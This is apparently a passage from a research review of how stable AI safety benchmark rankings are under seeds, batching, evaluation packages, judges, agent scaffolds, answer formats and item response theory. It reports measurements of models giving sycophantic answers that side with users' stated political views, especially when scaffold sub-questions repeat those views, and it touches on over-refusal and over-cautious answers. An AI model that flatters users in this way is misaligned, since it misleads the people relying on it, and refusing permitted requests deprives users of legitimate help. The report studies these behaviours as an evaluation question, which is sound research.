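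On BBQ, the settings alone explain 35% of the variation in free-form scores, and the choice of model explains 9%. As with scaffolds, though, only interactions between models and settings can change the ranking. Interactions of all kinds explain another 45%, but this includes interactions between settings, such as prompt and decoding, which can raise or lower all the models' scores together.

### How much do scores change when the settings stay the same?

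Some rankings will flip even if an evaluator only reruns the same test, because when a model samples its words at random, the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) affects what it writes.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label. The average was 24.9%. It fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as unsafe and to 11.4% when it counted as safe.

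Most of this does not apply to benchmarks that use a temperature of 0, although between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests still received different labels across five runs at that setting. At a temperature of 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

Some of the changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 2.5 gave exactly the same response all five times to 154 requests, but the judge's labels still varied for 9 of them. Larsen ran the judge at its default temperature of 1, which probably made it less consistent.

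The rest came from the models, which can write different text at temperature 0 because of how servers process requests. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server groups several users' requests into a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round each intermediate result, so a different order can give a slightly different total. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may then be different.

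Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether changing the batch affects safety scores. In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, it changed 0.51% of safety labels under automatic scoring. Kadadekar then read 63 responses that seemed to have flipped and judged that only 17 had. In most of the others, the model had refused both times in different words and the scorer had mislabeled one of the refusals. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

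Kadadekar also reran 55 suspected flips with software that does the arithmetic the same way whatever the batch. The standard software produced 22 flips and this version produced none, which is good evidence that batching caused the flips. One person did all the manual checking, and the models were tiny by current standards. A larger experiment with 15 models found flip rates from 0% to 2.39%, but it relied on automatic scoring.

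Flips on individual items change the total score much less, because changes from safe to unsafe partly cancel changes in the other direction. If a share *f* of *n* items flips between two runs, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the score typically changes by about √(*f*/*n*). *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed when it repeated tests with greedy decoding. On a benchmark of 295 items, flipping 4.3% of verdicts would typically move the score by about 1.2 points, and flipping a fifth would move it by about 2.6.

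This is too little to explain why Yi's lead of at least 15 points disappeared, but it is enough to reorder two models a point apart. It matters more on shorter tests. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ran 100 attack prompts with five different seeds and found that the standard deviation of a model's safety score could reach 4.8 points.

The choice of questions usually adds more uncertainty than variation between repeated runs. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, and the model always gives the same response to each prompt, the 95% interval for the attack's true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

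### One model in three evaluation packages

Most evaluators use a software package that comes with its own prompts and scoring code, so they don't choose every setting themselves. Li, Fan and Zhuang tested Qwen-2.5-7B in three popular packages: EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, Stanford's HELM, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. In each, they specified the same precision, greedy decoding, no worked examples and 300 items.

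On TruthfulQA, the model scored 46.0% in lm-evaluation-harness, 61.7% in HELM and 67.7% in Inspect, a span of 21.7 points. On BBQ, which only two of the packages offered, it scored 91.0% in HELM and 68.3% in Inspect, a difference of 22.7 points.

The packages do different things under the same benchmark name, so the researchers don't present this as a like-for-like comparison. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the full answers. Inspect labels the answers A to D and compares the probabilities of the letters. HELM joins the question and the options into one text and ranks the options from that text. The packages also format the conversation differently and may not have drawn the same 300 items. The results don't show how much each difference contributed, and with only one model they can't show a ranking reversal. They do show that scores from different packages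 may not be comparable even if the published settings match.

Two other studies compared their own results with HELM's. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) shared three models with HELM on 14 benchmarks. It ranked the models differently on four of them, and excluded those four because the models' scores mostly reflected failures to follow the required answer format. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compared scores item by item and found more basic problems. In one case, the same HELM recipe had selected different questions. In another, the official record for the model Pythia contained only empty responses, all scored zero, while the rerun produced real text. Most of these were not safety benchmarks, but the same faults could affect any test.

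An early version of SafetyRepro itself had such a fault: it cut off the end of long prompts, which sometimes removed the question the model was supposed to answer. Correcting this and seven other errors moved one of the 612 scores by 51 points.

### Larger and newer models

The three models in SafetyRepro are small and were already old when the study came out in May 2026. The researchers also quantized them, compressing them to about four bits per parameter to fit on a consumer graphics card. Quantization doesn't seem to be the main cause of the reversals, because the models' order was the same in 17 of 18 comparisons with uncompressed versions. But one score changed by 20.7 points, and the comparisons covered only a few of the simplest configurations.

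Model size may matter more. Li, Fan and Zhuang ran larger versions of Qwen (32 billion parameters) and Yi (34 billion) in the same simple configurations. The table shows the difference between each model's highest and lowest scores, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Qwen 32B | Yi 9B | Yi 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 49.4 | 63.1 | 21.7 | 27.5 |
| BBQ | 44.5 | 46.2 | 41.1 | 44.2 |
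| ToxiGen | 21.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 4.2 |
| XSTest | 34.6 | 6.8 | 13.9 | 2.0 |

The larger models are much steadier on XSTest, so the finding that all six orders are possible may apply only to small models. On TruthfulQA and BBQ, they are no steadier. Smaller swings don't guarantee a stable ranking, because the gaps between the models may shrink too. The study did not count reversals among larger models.

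*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) provides some evidence from more capable models, but only for one setting, the wording of the judge's instructions. Zhang collected responses from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, to 400 HarmBench requests. Sonnet 4.6 then judged the same responses using 12 differently worded sets of instructions, all based on the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the wording.

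The order of the models hardly changed. Applying SafetyRepro's flip rate to Zhang's published scores gives zero for 13 of the 15 model pairs. The rate is 2/12 (0.17) for GLM-5 and Sonnet and 1/12 (0.08) for Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet. In the three results that reversed a pair's usual order, the winning margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.8 points, and the largest is about seven responses out of 400. The average Kendall's tau is 0.89, far higher than in SafetyRepro.

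Stricter judge instructions raised most models' rates of harmful responses together. DeepSeek's rose the most, but it was already last, so its rank didn't change. Zhang changed only the judge's instructions, though, while SafetyRepro changed four settings at once. When Zhang also used different judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74. Both pairs that reversed include Sonnet, which was also judging its own responses.

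Larger differences between scorers can have larger effects. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested every combination of questions and scorers from five benchmarks on 13 open models, applying each scorer to the same responses. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which counts almost any answer as harmful, rated 97% of the responses to that benchmark's own questions as unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same responses as unsafe.

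Excluding the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rated nearly everything unsafe, the models at the top and bottom stayed close to their usual places. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two models whose safety training had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe. The models in the middle moved much more, and one with extra training on finance ranged over nine places. These rankings combine changes of scorer with changes of questions, so not all of that movement is due to the scorer.

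## Did the model's behaviour change, or only the test?

Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied different scorers to the same responses, so the differences in scores must have come from the test. Score changes caused by scaffolds are harder to interpret, because a scaffold changes the text a model receives and therefore what it writes. The model may be behaving less safely, or the scaffold may have altered the question so that it no longer tests what it was meant to.

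### How map-reduce loses the answer options

Map-reduce breaks multiple-choice questions by separating them from their answer options. For example, a TruthfulQA-style question about what happens to swallowed chewing gum might include the true answer (it passes through the body) and a popular myth (it stays in the stomach for seven years). In a direct call, the model sees every option and only has to recognise the true one. Under map-reduce, the splitting call might produce the sub-question "How does the body digest chewing gum?" A worker then has to answer from memory, without the options, and if it repeats the myth, the reducer may choose the matching option.

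Gringras traced the text passing between the calls. Option markers appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only 8 of 423 worker inputs (0 of 150, 3 of 148 and 5 of 125). The other 75 splitting inputs had no markers, perhaps because they came from open-ended items. Even if only half of the worker inputs could have contained options, markers appeared in only about 4% of those (8 of about 210).

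The cost differed greatly between models. On TruthfulQA, map-reduce lowered scores by anything from 1 to 38 points.

Options can also disappear by accident. When Gringras first ran BBQ through commercial agent frameworks, no model chose the "unknown" option, which looked like a large rise in bias. The data file stored the options separately from the question, and the loading code had never added them to the prompt, so the models never saw "unknown" as an option.

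### Putting the options back

To find out how much of the loss came from the missing options, Gringras built a version of map-reduce that adds them to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Each of five models answered 200 items from BBQ and TruthfulQA this way, and Gringras compared the results with the same model's earlier responses to the same items. If *D* is the score in direct calls, *M* the score under ordinary map-reduce and *R* the score with the options restored, then

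share of the loss recovered = (*R* − *M*) / (*D* − *M*)

Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their loss. Llama 4 recovered none.

An earlier version of the study gives the scores behind a nearly identical range, 40% to 89%:

| Model | Direct | Ordinary map-reduce | Map-reduce with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% |
| Mistral | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% |
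| DeepSeek | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% |
| Llama 4 | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Llama 4 lost only 5 points under ordinary map-reduce, so it had little to recover. That small loss also moved it from last place to second, reversing the order of three of the ten pairs of models. With the options restored, it drops to fourth. Two pairs are still out of their original order, but the models in each are no more than a point apart.

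The swap between DeepSeek and Llama 4 was the best supported in the overall rankings. On these items, Llama leads DeepSeek by 23.4 points under ordinary map-reduce but by only 0.5 with the options restored, so most of the swap seems to come from the missing options.

The recovery percentages are rough, because with 200 items a score can easily be off by 3 points, a fifth of a 15-point loss. The repair also adds an instruction, which may have helped on its own. GPT-5.2 recovered only 40% in the earlier version, so something else about splitting the question probably hurts it.

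Longer reasoning is unlikely to be the reason map-reduce lowers scores. The earlier version tested this with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason before answering but leaves the question and options intact. On the same 200 items, chain-of-thought prompting changed five models' scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered them by 5.5 to 30.0 points. This control can't rule out harm from dividing the work between several calls.

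### When sub-questions repeat the user's opinions

Map-reduce changed the sycophancy questions in another way. These questions describe the user, often including their political views, before asking for the model's opinion. The splitting call sometimes copied those views into the sub-questions, so a worker could get a question that already leaned towards the user's side.

Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's political leaning, values and stated opinions. Across five models, 60.3% of final answers were sycophantic when the sub-questions contained none of these, 70.8% when there was one and 85.3% when there were two or more.

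Copying the user's views into sub-questions may partly explain why Opus fell on this benchmark while Llama 4 rose. In the earlier version of the study, Opus did this on 50.4% of items and Llama 4 on 25.8%. Opus resisted the user's opinion 18.7% of the time when its sub-questions included the views and 46.0% of the time when they didn't. If Opus had copied the views as rarely as Llama 4 did, and these two rates had stayed the same, it would have resisted about 39% of the time. It actually resisted 32.2% of the time under map-reduce and 49.0% in direct calls, so copying would account for less than half of the drop.

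The registered plan did not include this analysis, which relied on simple text patterns to detect the user's views. The items on which a model copies the user's views may also be the ones where those views are hardest to resist.

### Multiple choice and open-ended answers

The missing options led Gringras to test answer format directly. Five models each answered 220 questions with and without options, both in direct calls and in a scaffold that combined several answers to the full question. This produced 4,400 responses. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and a set of factual questions about AI served as controls.

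| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Factual questions about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

MMLU probably becomes harder without answer options because the model has to produce the right answer instead of recognising it. On the safety benchmarks, an open-ended answer lets a model express doubt or set out both sides, and the scorer may count that as safe.

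On sycophancy, changing the format also changed which model came first. Opus 4.6 rose from 42.1% in multiple choice to 75.0% in open-ended form, while GPT-5.2 rose only from 57.1% to 60.0%.

The evidence for this reversal is weaker than the 15-point leads suggest. Each score comes from 70 questions answered twice, once in each configuration. If the second answer adds little information, each lead is slightly less than two standard errors and the 30-point swing is about 2.6. The main study also found the opposite order in multiple choice, with Opus leading GPT-5.2 by 6.5 points on 500 sycophancy items in direct calls. By that measure, Opus leads in both formats and the ranking doesn't reverse. The two multiple-choice results could differ because this experiment used fewer questions or because half its answers came through a scaffold.

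It is also unclear whether the format caused the gaps, because the scoring method changed too. A program matched the multiple-choice letters to an answer key, while Gemini 3 Flash judged the open-ended responses. A lenient judge would raise open-ended scores even if the models behaved the same way.

*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* argues that a lenient judge would have raised the control scores too. But the factual control has only ten questions, and the judge used a different rubric for each benchmark, so it could have been lenient on sycophancy and strict on facts. An automated review of 30 open-ended BBQ responses found no lenient scoring, but no human checked the result. The October revision acknowledges that it would be better to have people score the responses without knowing which model wrote them.

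The same post also concludes that "the scaffold finding was actually a format finding", partly because map-reduce had no effect once the format was held constant. The October revision undermines that argument. The scaffold in the format experiment gave every call the full question, including any options, whereas ordinary map-reduce removes the options. The case for format as the main cause now rests on the repair experiment.

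There is independent evidence that answer format can change how models rank. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 360 gender questions from BBQ. They asked each question ten times in every version and rotated the order of the options. Mistral 7B was the most biased of the three in multiple choice and the least biased in open-ended form.

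One of their examples shows how differently models can respond when the answer options are removed. A passage describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who is afraid of failing because maths is too hard. The question is who is bad at maths. With options, Mistral chose the boy and Gemma 12B chose "undetermined". Without options, Gemma named the boy, while Mistral replied that the passage didn't directly say who was bad at maths.

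Merzlyakova and colleagues argue that these differences are not only measurement artefacts. Multiple choice pushes a model to commit to an answer, while an open question allows it to hold back, so the two formats may reveal different behaviours. But they face the same problem as Gringras. Another language model sorted the open-ended responses into categories and put refusals, expressions of doubt and irrelevant replies together under "unknown", so some of the fall in measured bias could come from that sorting.

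### Same number of calls, different instructions

The instructions inside a scaffold can change scores even when its structure stays the same. Gringras's chains of review calls all had the same length and differed only in their instructions. The table compares the neutral instructions with the aggressive ones, which told the model to search for bias on BBQ and for misconceptions on TruthfulQA. Each score comes from 300 items.

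| Model | BBQ, neutral | BBQ, aggressive | TruthfulQA, neutral | TruthfulQA, aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 89.7% | 92.3% | 97.0% |
| Llama 4 | 93.0% | 87.7% | 79.3% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek | 91.0% | 79.0% | 79.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.3% | 79.7% | 86.3% | 93.7% |
| Mistral | 89.3% | 66.7% | 79.7% | 90.0% |

Every model lost points on BBQ and gained them on TruthfulQA. The extra calls can't explain this, because the neutral chain has them too.

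The models stayed in nearly the same order, but the gaps between their scores changed. DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 swapped places on BBQ, where they finished 0.7 points apart, and no pair swapped on TruthfulQA. The gap between first and last grew from 5.7 points to 27.3 on BBQ and shrank from 18.4 to 11.0 on TruthfulQA. Gringras did not run the significance tests planned for this experiment, but changes of 10 or 20 points on 300 items are too large to be noise.

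Gringras's post suggests that reconsidering an answer does harm when models are usually right and helps when they are often wrong. Opus and Gemini don't fit that explanation, because they already scored above 92% on TruthfulQA and still improved slightly. The wording of the instructions explains the results better. If a reviewer is looking for bias, an answer that names the older person or the woman looks suspicious, even when the passage supports it.

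The losses occurred where this explanation predicts. In the earlier version of the study, they were on BBQ items whose passage gives the answer, where Mistral lost 44 points and GPT-5.2 lost 26.7. The multi-agent critic's 17-point loss on the same kind of item in the main study also fits this explanation.

Adding another reviewer can undo some of this damage. In a CrewAI test of 150 BBQ items with DeepSeek, a bias-checking agent wrongly changed 29 answers, all on items where the passage gave the answer. A third agent, told to adjudicate, reversed 26 of those changes and introduced no new errors.

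The models wrote different answers in these experiments, so their behaviour did change, but they may not have become less safe. A model that is too cautious to name the person the passage identifies gets the same zero on BBQ as a model that relies on a stereotype.

### Scorers and unreadable answers

A scorer can also create a scaffold effect where none exists. Gringras compared an LLM judge with a simple keyword scorer. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings that Gringras checked:

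- It suggested that a scaffold had reduced agreement between models by 28.6 points. The judge found no change.
- It showed DeepSeek becoming softer on borderline requests by 14.2 points. The judge found a change of 3.6 points in the opposite direction.
- It flagged 160 of 407 intermediate calls for leaking information. The judge flagged 18.
- It sorted the models into three distinct types, according to how often they refused in intermediate calls compared with final answers. With the judge, the models differed in this way only on clear-cut requests. On borderline ones, all of them refused far less often in intermediate calls than in final answers.

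The fifth finding, a fall in over-refusal under map-reduce, was about the same with both scorers. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the keyword scorer tended to score long refusals with explanations as partial compliance. Scaffolds often produce longer responses, so this kind of error can easily look like an effect of the scaffold.

LLM judges agree with each other much more, at least about refusals. In Gringras's check, Gemini 3 Flash and Opus 4.6 gave the same label to 94.7% of the responses (kappa 0.86). *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that judges agreed most about refusal and less about whether a response was safe.

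In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges labelling the same Gemini responses agreed closely on refusal (kappa 0.955) but much less on unsafe compliance (0.471). In a pilot, replacing one judge with the other raised the overall rate of unsafe compliance from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the main difference between experimental conditions fell only from 11.5 points to 9.9. In Zhang's HarmBench results, changing the judge's instructions also affected the models' rates much more than their order. Comparisons made with one judge therefore seem safer than comparisons of scores from different judges.

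Multiple-choice tests are scored without a judge, by a program that finds the answer in each response. Gringras's program used the last valid answer marker, because Llama 4 often discussed several options before settling on one. Using the first marker instead would have lowered Llama 4's BBQ score in the review experiment by 16.3 points, enough to put it last of the six models. The choice of marker made little difference to the other models' scores.

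Some responses contain no answer the program can read. Suppose a model gives *c* safe answers to *n* items, and *u* of its responses are unreadable. Its score is *c*/*n* if the unreadable responses count as unsafe and *c*/(*n* − *u*) if they are dropped. For example, suppose model A's responses are all readable and it scores 88%, while 5% of model B's responses are unreadable and 91% of the rest are safe. B leads by 3 points if the evaluator drops its unreadable responses, but scores about 86.5% and falls behind A if they count as unsafe.

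In Gringras's tests of Gemini 3 Pro on multiple-choice benchmarks, the ReAct scaffold raised the share of unreadable responses from 1.0% to 3.4%. If those responses count as unsafe, Gemini's score falls by 1.6 points under ReAct. If they are dropped, it rises by 0.6 points. The share of unreadable responses also varied with the service running the model, from 0.6% through each of Google's own two services to 3.0% through the reseller OpenRouter, where a limit on output length applied.

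Unparseable answers are much more common among small models. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on TruthfulQA, a pattern-matching program could not parse 66.3% of responses from the smallest EuroLLM model (1.7 billion parameters), but parsed every response from the 9-billion version. A ranking of those two models would partly measure how well they follow formatting instructions.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found an even more extreme case in cybersecurity tests. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its whole response had to match the answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The paper also found that differences in how similar tasks calculate scores moved some of the ten models it tested by up to five places in the rankings.

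### An artefact or a property of the system?

An evaluator can treat these effects as faults in the test, and so restore the missing options, fix the scorer and compare the models again. This makes sense if the question is about the models themselves, because a program's failure to pass on option C doesn't make DeepSeek more biased.

Research on agents tends to take the other view. *HarnessRisk* (2026) evaluated 14 combinations of model and agent framework. It defines safety as a joint property of the two and found that model rankings can change substantially between frameworks. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) concludes that testing a model's safety should not replace testing the scientific agent built on it, and recommends retesting the agent whenever its model, instructions, tools or control logic change. On this view, a biased answer is just as bad for the user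 whether the model or the scaffold caused it.

The second view is right about deployed products, but only if the test loses the same information as the product. A complaints system that sorts each message into one of five fixed categories could lose those categories on the way to its workers, just as map-reduce lost BBQ's options. A system that writes free-text replies has no options to lose, and much of the drop under map-reduce would therefore have little relevance to it. Similarly, unreadable answers are real failures in a product where another program has to read the answer letter, but a person reading the reply might not notice them.

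Other effects are easier to classify. When a keyword scorer mistakes a refusal for compliance, the error affects only the test, unless the product uses the same filter. Instructions to search for bias and sub-questions that repeat the user's opinions would probably change the answers in any product that included them.

Testing the whole system has a drawback, however. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* could not identify which parts of its agents caused the changes it observed, and without knowing that, we can't apply a score to a system built differently. Gringras's repair experiment is more useful here because it does little more than restore the missing options. It suggests that a company using ordinary map-reduce for multiple-choice decisions has good reason to prefer Llama 4 to DeepSeek, but that most of Llama 4's advantage would disappear if the company passed the options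 to every worker.

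## Which reversals can item response theory explain?

When DeepSeek fell behind Llama 4 under map-reduce, the scaffold might have affected the two models differently, or it might have made the questions harder for every model. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that testing experts use for exams such as the SAT, explains each response by the test-taker's ability and the properties of the question. It helps separate the two explanations because, under fairly weak assumptions, making the questions harder for every model can't reverse a clear lead.

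### The two-parameter model

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a version of IRT with two parameters for each item. It gives the probability that a language model responds safely as

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

- **θ** (theta) is the language model's latent ability, which here means its tendency to respond as the benchmark rewards. On a test of over-refusal, a model with a high θ is one that answers harmless prompts.
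- ***b*** is the item's difficulty. A model whose θ equals *b* has an even chance of passing.
- ***a*** is the item's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises as θ passes *b*.

θ and *b* enter the formula only as a difference. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) points out that adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty therefore leaves the result unchanged. The zero point is a convention, and researchers usually set the average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

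An item's curve plots the chance of passing against θ. An easy item that discriminates weakly (*a* = 1, *b* = −1) has a curve that rises gradually. A hard item that discriminates sharply (*a* = 2.5, *b* = 1) has a curve that stays close to zero for weak models, climbs steeply around θ = 1 and then levels off near 100%.

| Ability (θ) | Chance of passing the easy item | Chance of passing the hard item |
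|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 1% |
| 0 | 73% | 8% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 95% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 99% |

The curves cross at about θ = 2.3, so the strongest models pass the "hard" item slightly more often than the "easy" one. Which item is harder can therefore depend on the model. But the percentages in each column always rise with θ, so the models rank in the same order on both items.

The hard item separates a model at θ = 0 from one at θ = 1 much better than the easy item does, because the two models' chances differ by 42 points on the hard item and only 15 on the easy one. Fisher information, which measures how much one response narrows the estimate of ability, is highest for items that discriminate sharply and whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

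### Fitting abilities and items together

An evaluator starts with only a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each model and a column for each item. To estimate how hard an item is, the evaluator needs to know how able the models that failed it are, but estimating their abilities requires knowing how hard the items are.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues deal with this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve. They find the item parameters that make the whole table most probable, averaging over that curve, and then hold those parameters fixed while estimating each model's ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) similarly adds new models to an existing fit by keeping the old item parameters and finding the θ that best explains each new model's responses.

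Two models with the same plain safety score can have different estimated abilities, because passing an item counts toward ability in proportion to the item's discrimination. In practice, ranking models by ability and by score gives similar results. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, compared the two rankings on six safety benchmarks and found a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on each.

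Fits become unstable with few models. Suppose 40 models take a test, and the nine most able pass a certain item while the other 31 fail it. The steeper the item's curve, the better it matches this perfect split, so the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. Difficulty estimates can also diverge when nearly all models pass an item or nearly all fail it.

*Estimability before accuracy* shows how large the errors can get in simulated classroom tests where no item had a true discrimination much above 2. The highest fitted discrimination averaged 5.77 with 40 students and 2.64 with 200. In number of test-takers, AI benchmarks are closer to the 40-student test than to a national exam, which may have many thousands. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that benchmark data often depart from the human testing conditions that standard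 methods assume.

The usual remedy is regularization, which penalises extreme parameter values unless the data strongly support them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much it helps by splitting their models into two random halves and fitting each half separately. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half and measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without regularization, the top AdvBench items kept only 28% of their fitted discrimination, and the top HarmBench items kept 38%. With regularization, those figures rose to 68% and 76%.

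Some loss of discrimination is inevitable, because choosing the top 25 items favours those whose discrimination the first fit overestimated by chance. But even with regularization, about a third of the apparent discrimination on AdvBench disappeared. A single fit is therefore not enough to support a claim that a particular item separates safe models from unsafe ones.

Gringras tested six models and SafetyRepro compared three, far too few to estimate the parameters of hundreds of items. For studies of that size, IRT is mainly useful for reasoning about what could have caused a reversal.

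### Why not use one parameter?

A simpler version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reject it because the fitted discriminations varied by roughly a factor of ten within every benchmark. Their likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, also rejected equal discrimination on all eight benchmarks, with p-values below 10<sup>−109</sup>.

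However, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common criterion that penalises every extra parameter, selects the one-parameter model on seven of the eight benchmarks. With about 170 models, the penalty is roughly 5 points for each of 200 to 1,300 extra discrimination parameters. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the result to this penalty rather than to items discriminating equally. They are probably right that items differ, but the BIC result is also a reason for caution about estimating so many parameters from so few models.

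The choice of version seems to matter little for rankings. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, fitted both versions to 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The two-parameter version fitted better, but the ability estimates from the two versions correlated at 0.995.

### Why one ability can't reverse a clear lead

The argument in this part is a deduction from the IRT model, not an experimental finding. A language model's expected score on *n* items is the average of its chances of passing them:

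*T*(θ) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *P<sub>j</sub>*(θ)

Each item's curve has the slope *a<sub>j</sub>P<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *P<sub>j</sub>*), which is positive whenever the discrimination *a<sub>j</sub>* is positive. An average of rising curves also rises, so the model with the higher θ has the higher expected score on the full benchmark and on any subset of its items, such as the hardest half.

Suppose a scaffold changes the difficulty and discrimination of the items in the same way for every language model. It might make one item much harder, make another easier and flatten the curve of a third. As long as every discrimination stays positive, the new curves still rise, and A still has the higher expected score. We can describe a uniform change as either harder items or less able models, because raising every *b* by 0.6 has the same effect as lowering every θ by 0.6.

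But the gap between A and B can grow or shrink. If it shrinks enough, B may outscore A in a particular run by chance. Even then, A is still more likely to finish ahead if the items are independent. A's chance of reaching any given score is at least as high as B's, which *Microstate Response Model* (2026) calls stochastic ordering.

The result holds whatever the exact shape of the curves, as long as they rise with ability. Some IRT models add a minimum chance of passing to allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, but their curves still rise. *Smoothness-constrained model for nonparametric item response theory* (2017) describes a version that has no formula for the curves and requires only that the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

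Titz (2025), in *State-trace analysis meets personality measurement*, uses the same reasoning to check whether personality questionnaires measure what they are supposed to. If a single trait drives the answers to two questions, and neither answer falls as the trait rises, the two questions can't rank people in opposite orders. If they do, either a second trait is involved or one of the answers sometimes falls as the first trait rises. Titz compares this to distance and travel time, which normally increase together. If a shorter journey takes longer, something else must be involved, such as a traffic jam.

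### A common shift and a model-specific shift

An invented benchmark of 500 items illustrates the difference. Half the items are easy (discrimination *a* = 1, difficulty *b* = −1), and half are harder and more discriminating (*a* = 2, *b* = 0). Model A has an ability of 0.8 and model B has an ability of 0.4.

| Configuration | A's expected score | B's expected score | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 84.5% | 74.6% | A by 9.9 points |
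| Every item harder by 0.6 | 68.4% | 54.6% | A by 13.8 points |
| Every item a fifth as discriminating | 58.4% | 55.5% | A by 2.9 points |
| A's ability falls by 1.0 and B's by 0.2 | 54.6% | 68.4% | B by 13.8 points |

The second and fourth rows have the same average score (61.5%) and the same average loss of ability (0.6). Model A stays ahead in the second row, where both models lose the same amount of ability, but falls behind B in the fourth, where it loses more than B does.

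In the third row, the gap has shrunk to slightly less than its standard error of 3.1 points. B would score higher in about one run in six, although its ability is still lower. Adding enough items should eliminate such a reversal. It would not eliminate the reversal in the fourth row, because B's lead there is more than four standard errors.

The third row also shows that models can lose different amounts even when a scaffold changes every item identically for all of them. A loses 26 points and B loses 19, because flatter curves pull every score towards 50%. If the models' abilities varied more widely, a drop in discrimination could even lower the strong models' scores and raise the weak ones'. Gringras's finding that scaffolds shift some models' odds more than others' therefore doesn't alone prove that the models' abilities moved by different amounts. A reversal is stronger evidence of that,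 provided that the leads before and after it are both too large to be noise.

### What can cause a reversal beyond noise

If the probability of passing each item rises with ability, a reversal too large to be noise has three possible explanations: the scaffold change shifted the models' abilities by different amounts, some items work differently for different models, or the test measures more than one ability.

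**Abilities shift by different amounts.** Research on coding agents has measured this directly. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent's ability as the sum of two numbers, one for the language model and one for the scaffold:

θ<sub>agent</sub> = θ<sub>model</sub> + θ<sub>scaffold</sub>

Under this formula, a scaffold adds the same amount to every language model, so it can never change their order. Bulut adds a third term for each pairing of model and scaffold, which allows the order to change.

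Most models on the SWE-bench leaderboard appear in only one scaffold, which makes it hard to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Bulut also analysed a smaller set of 35 runs in which every model appears in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold has at least two models. The language model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the specific pairing of the two for 5%. Dropping the pairing term made the fit significantly worse, so ability is not quite the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect. But when Bulut compared pairs of models in the same two scaffolds, the order reversed in only 2 of 15 cases, both with small gaps.

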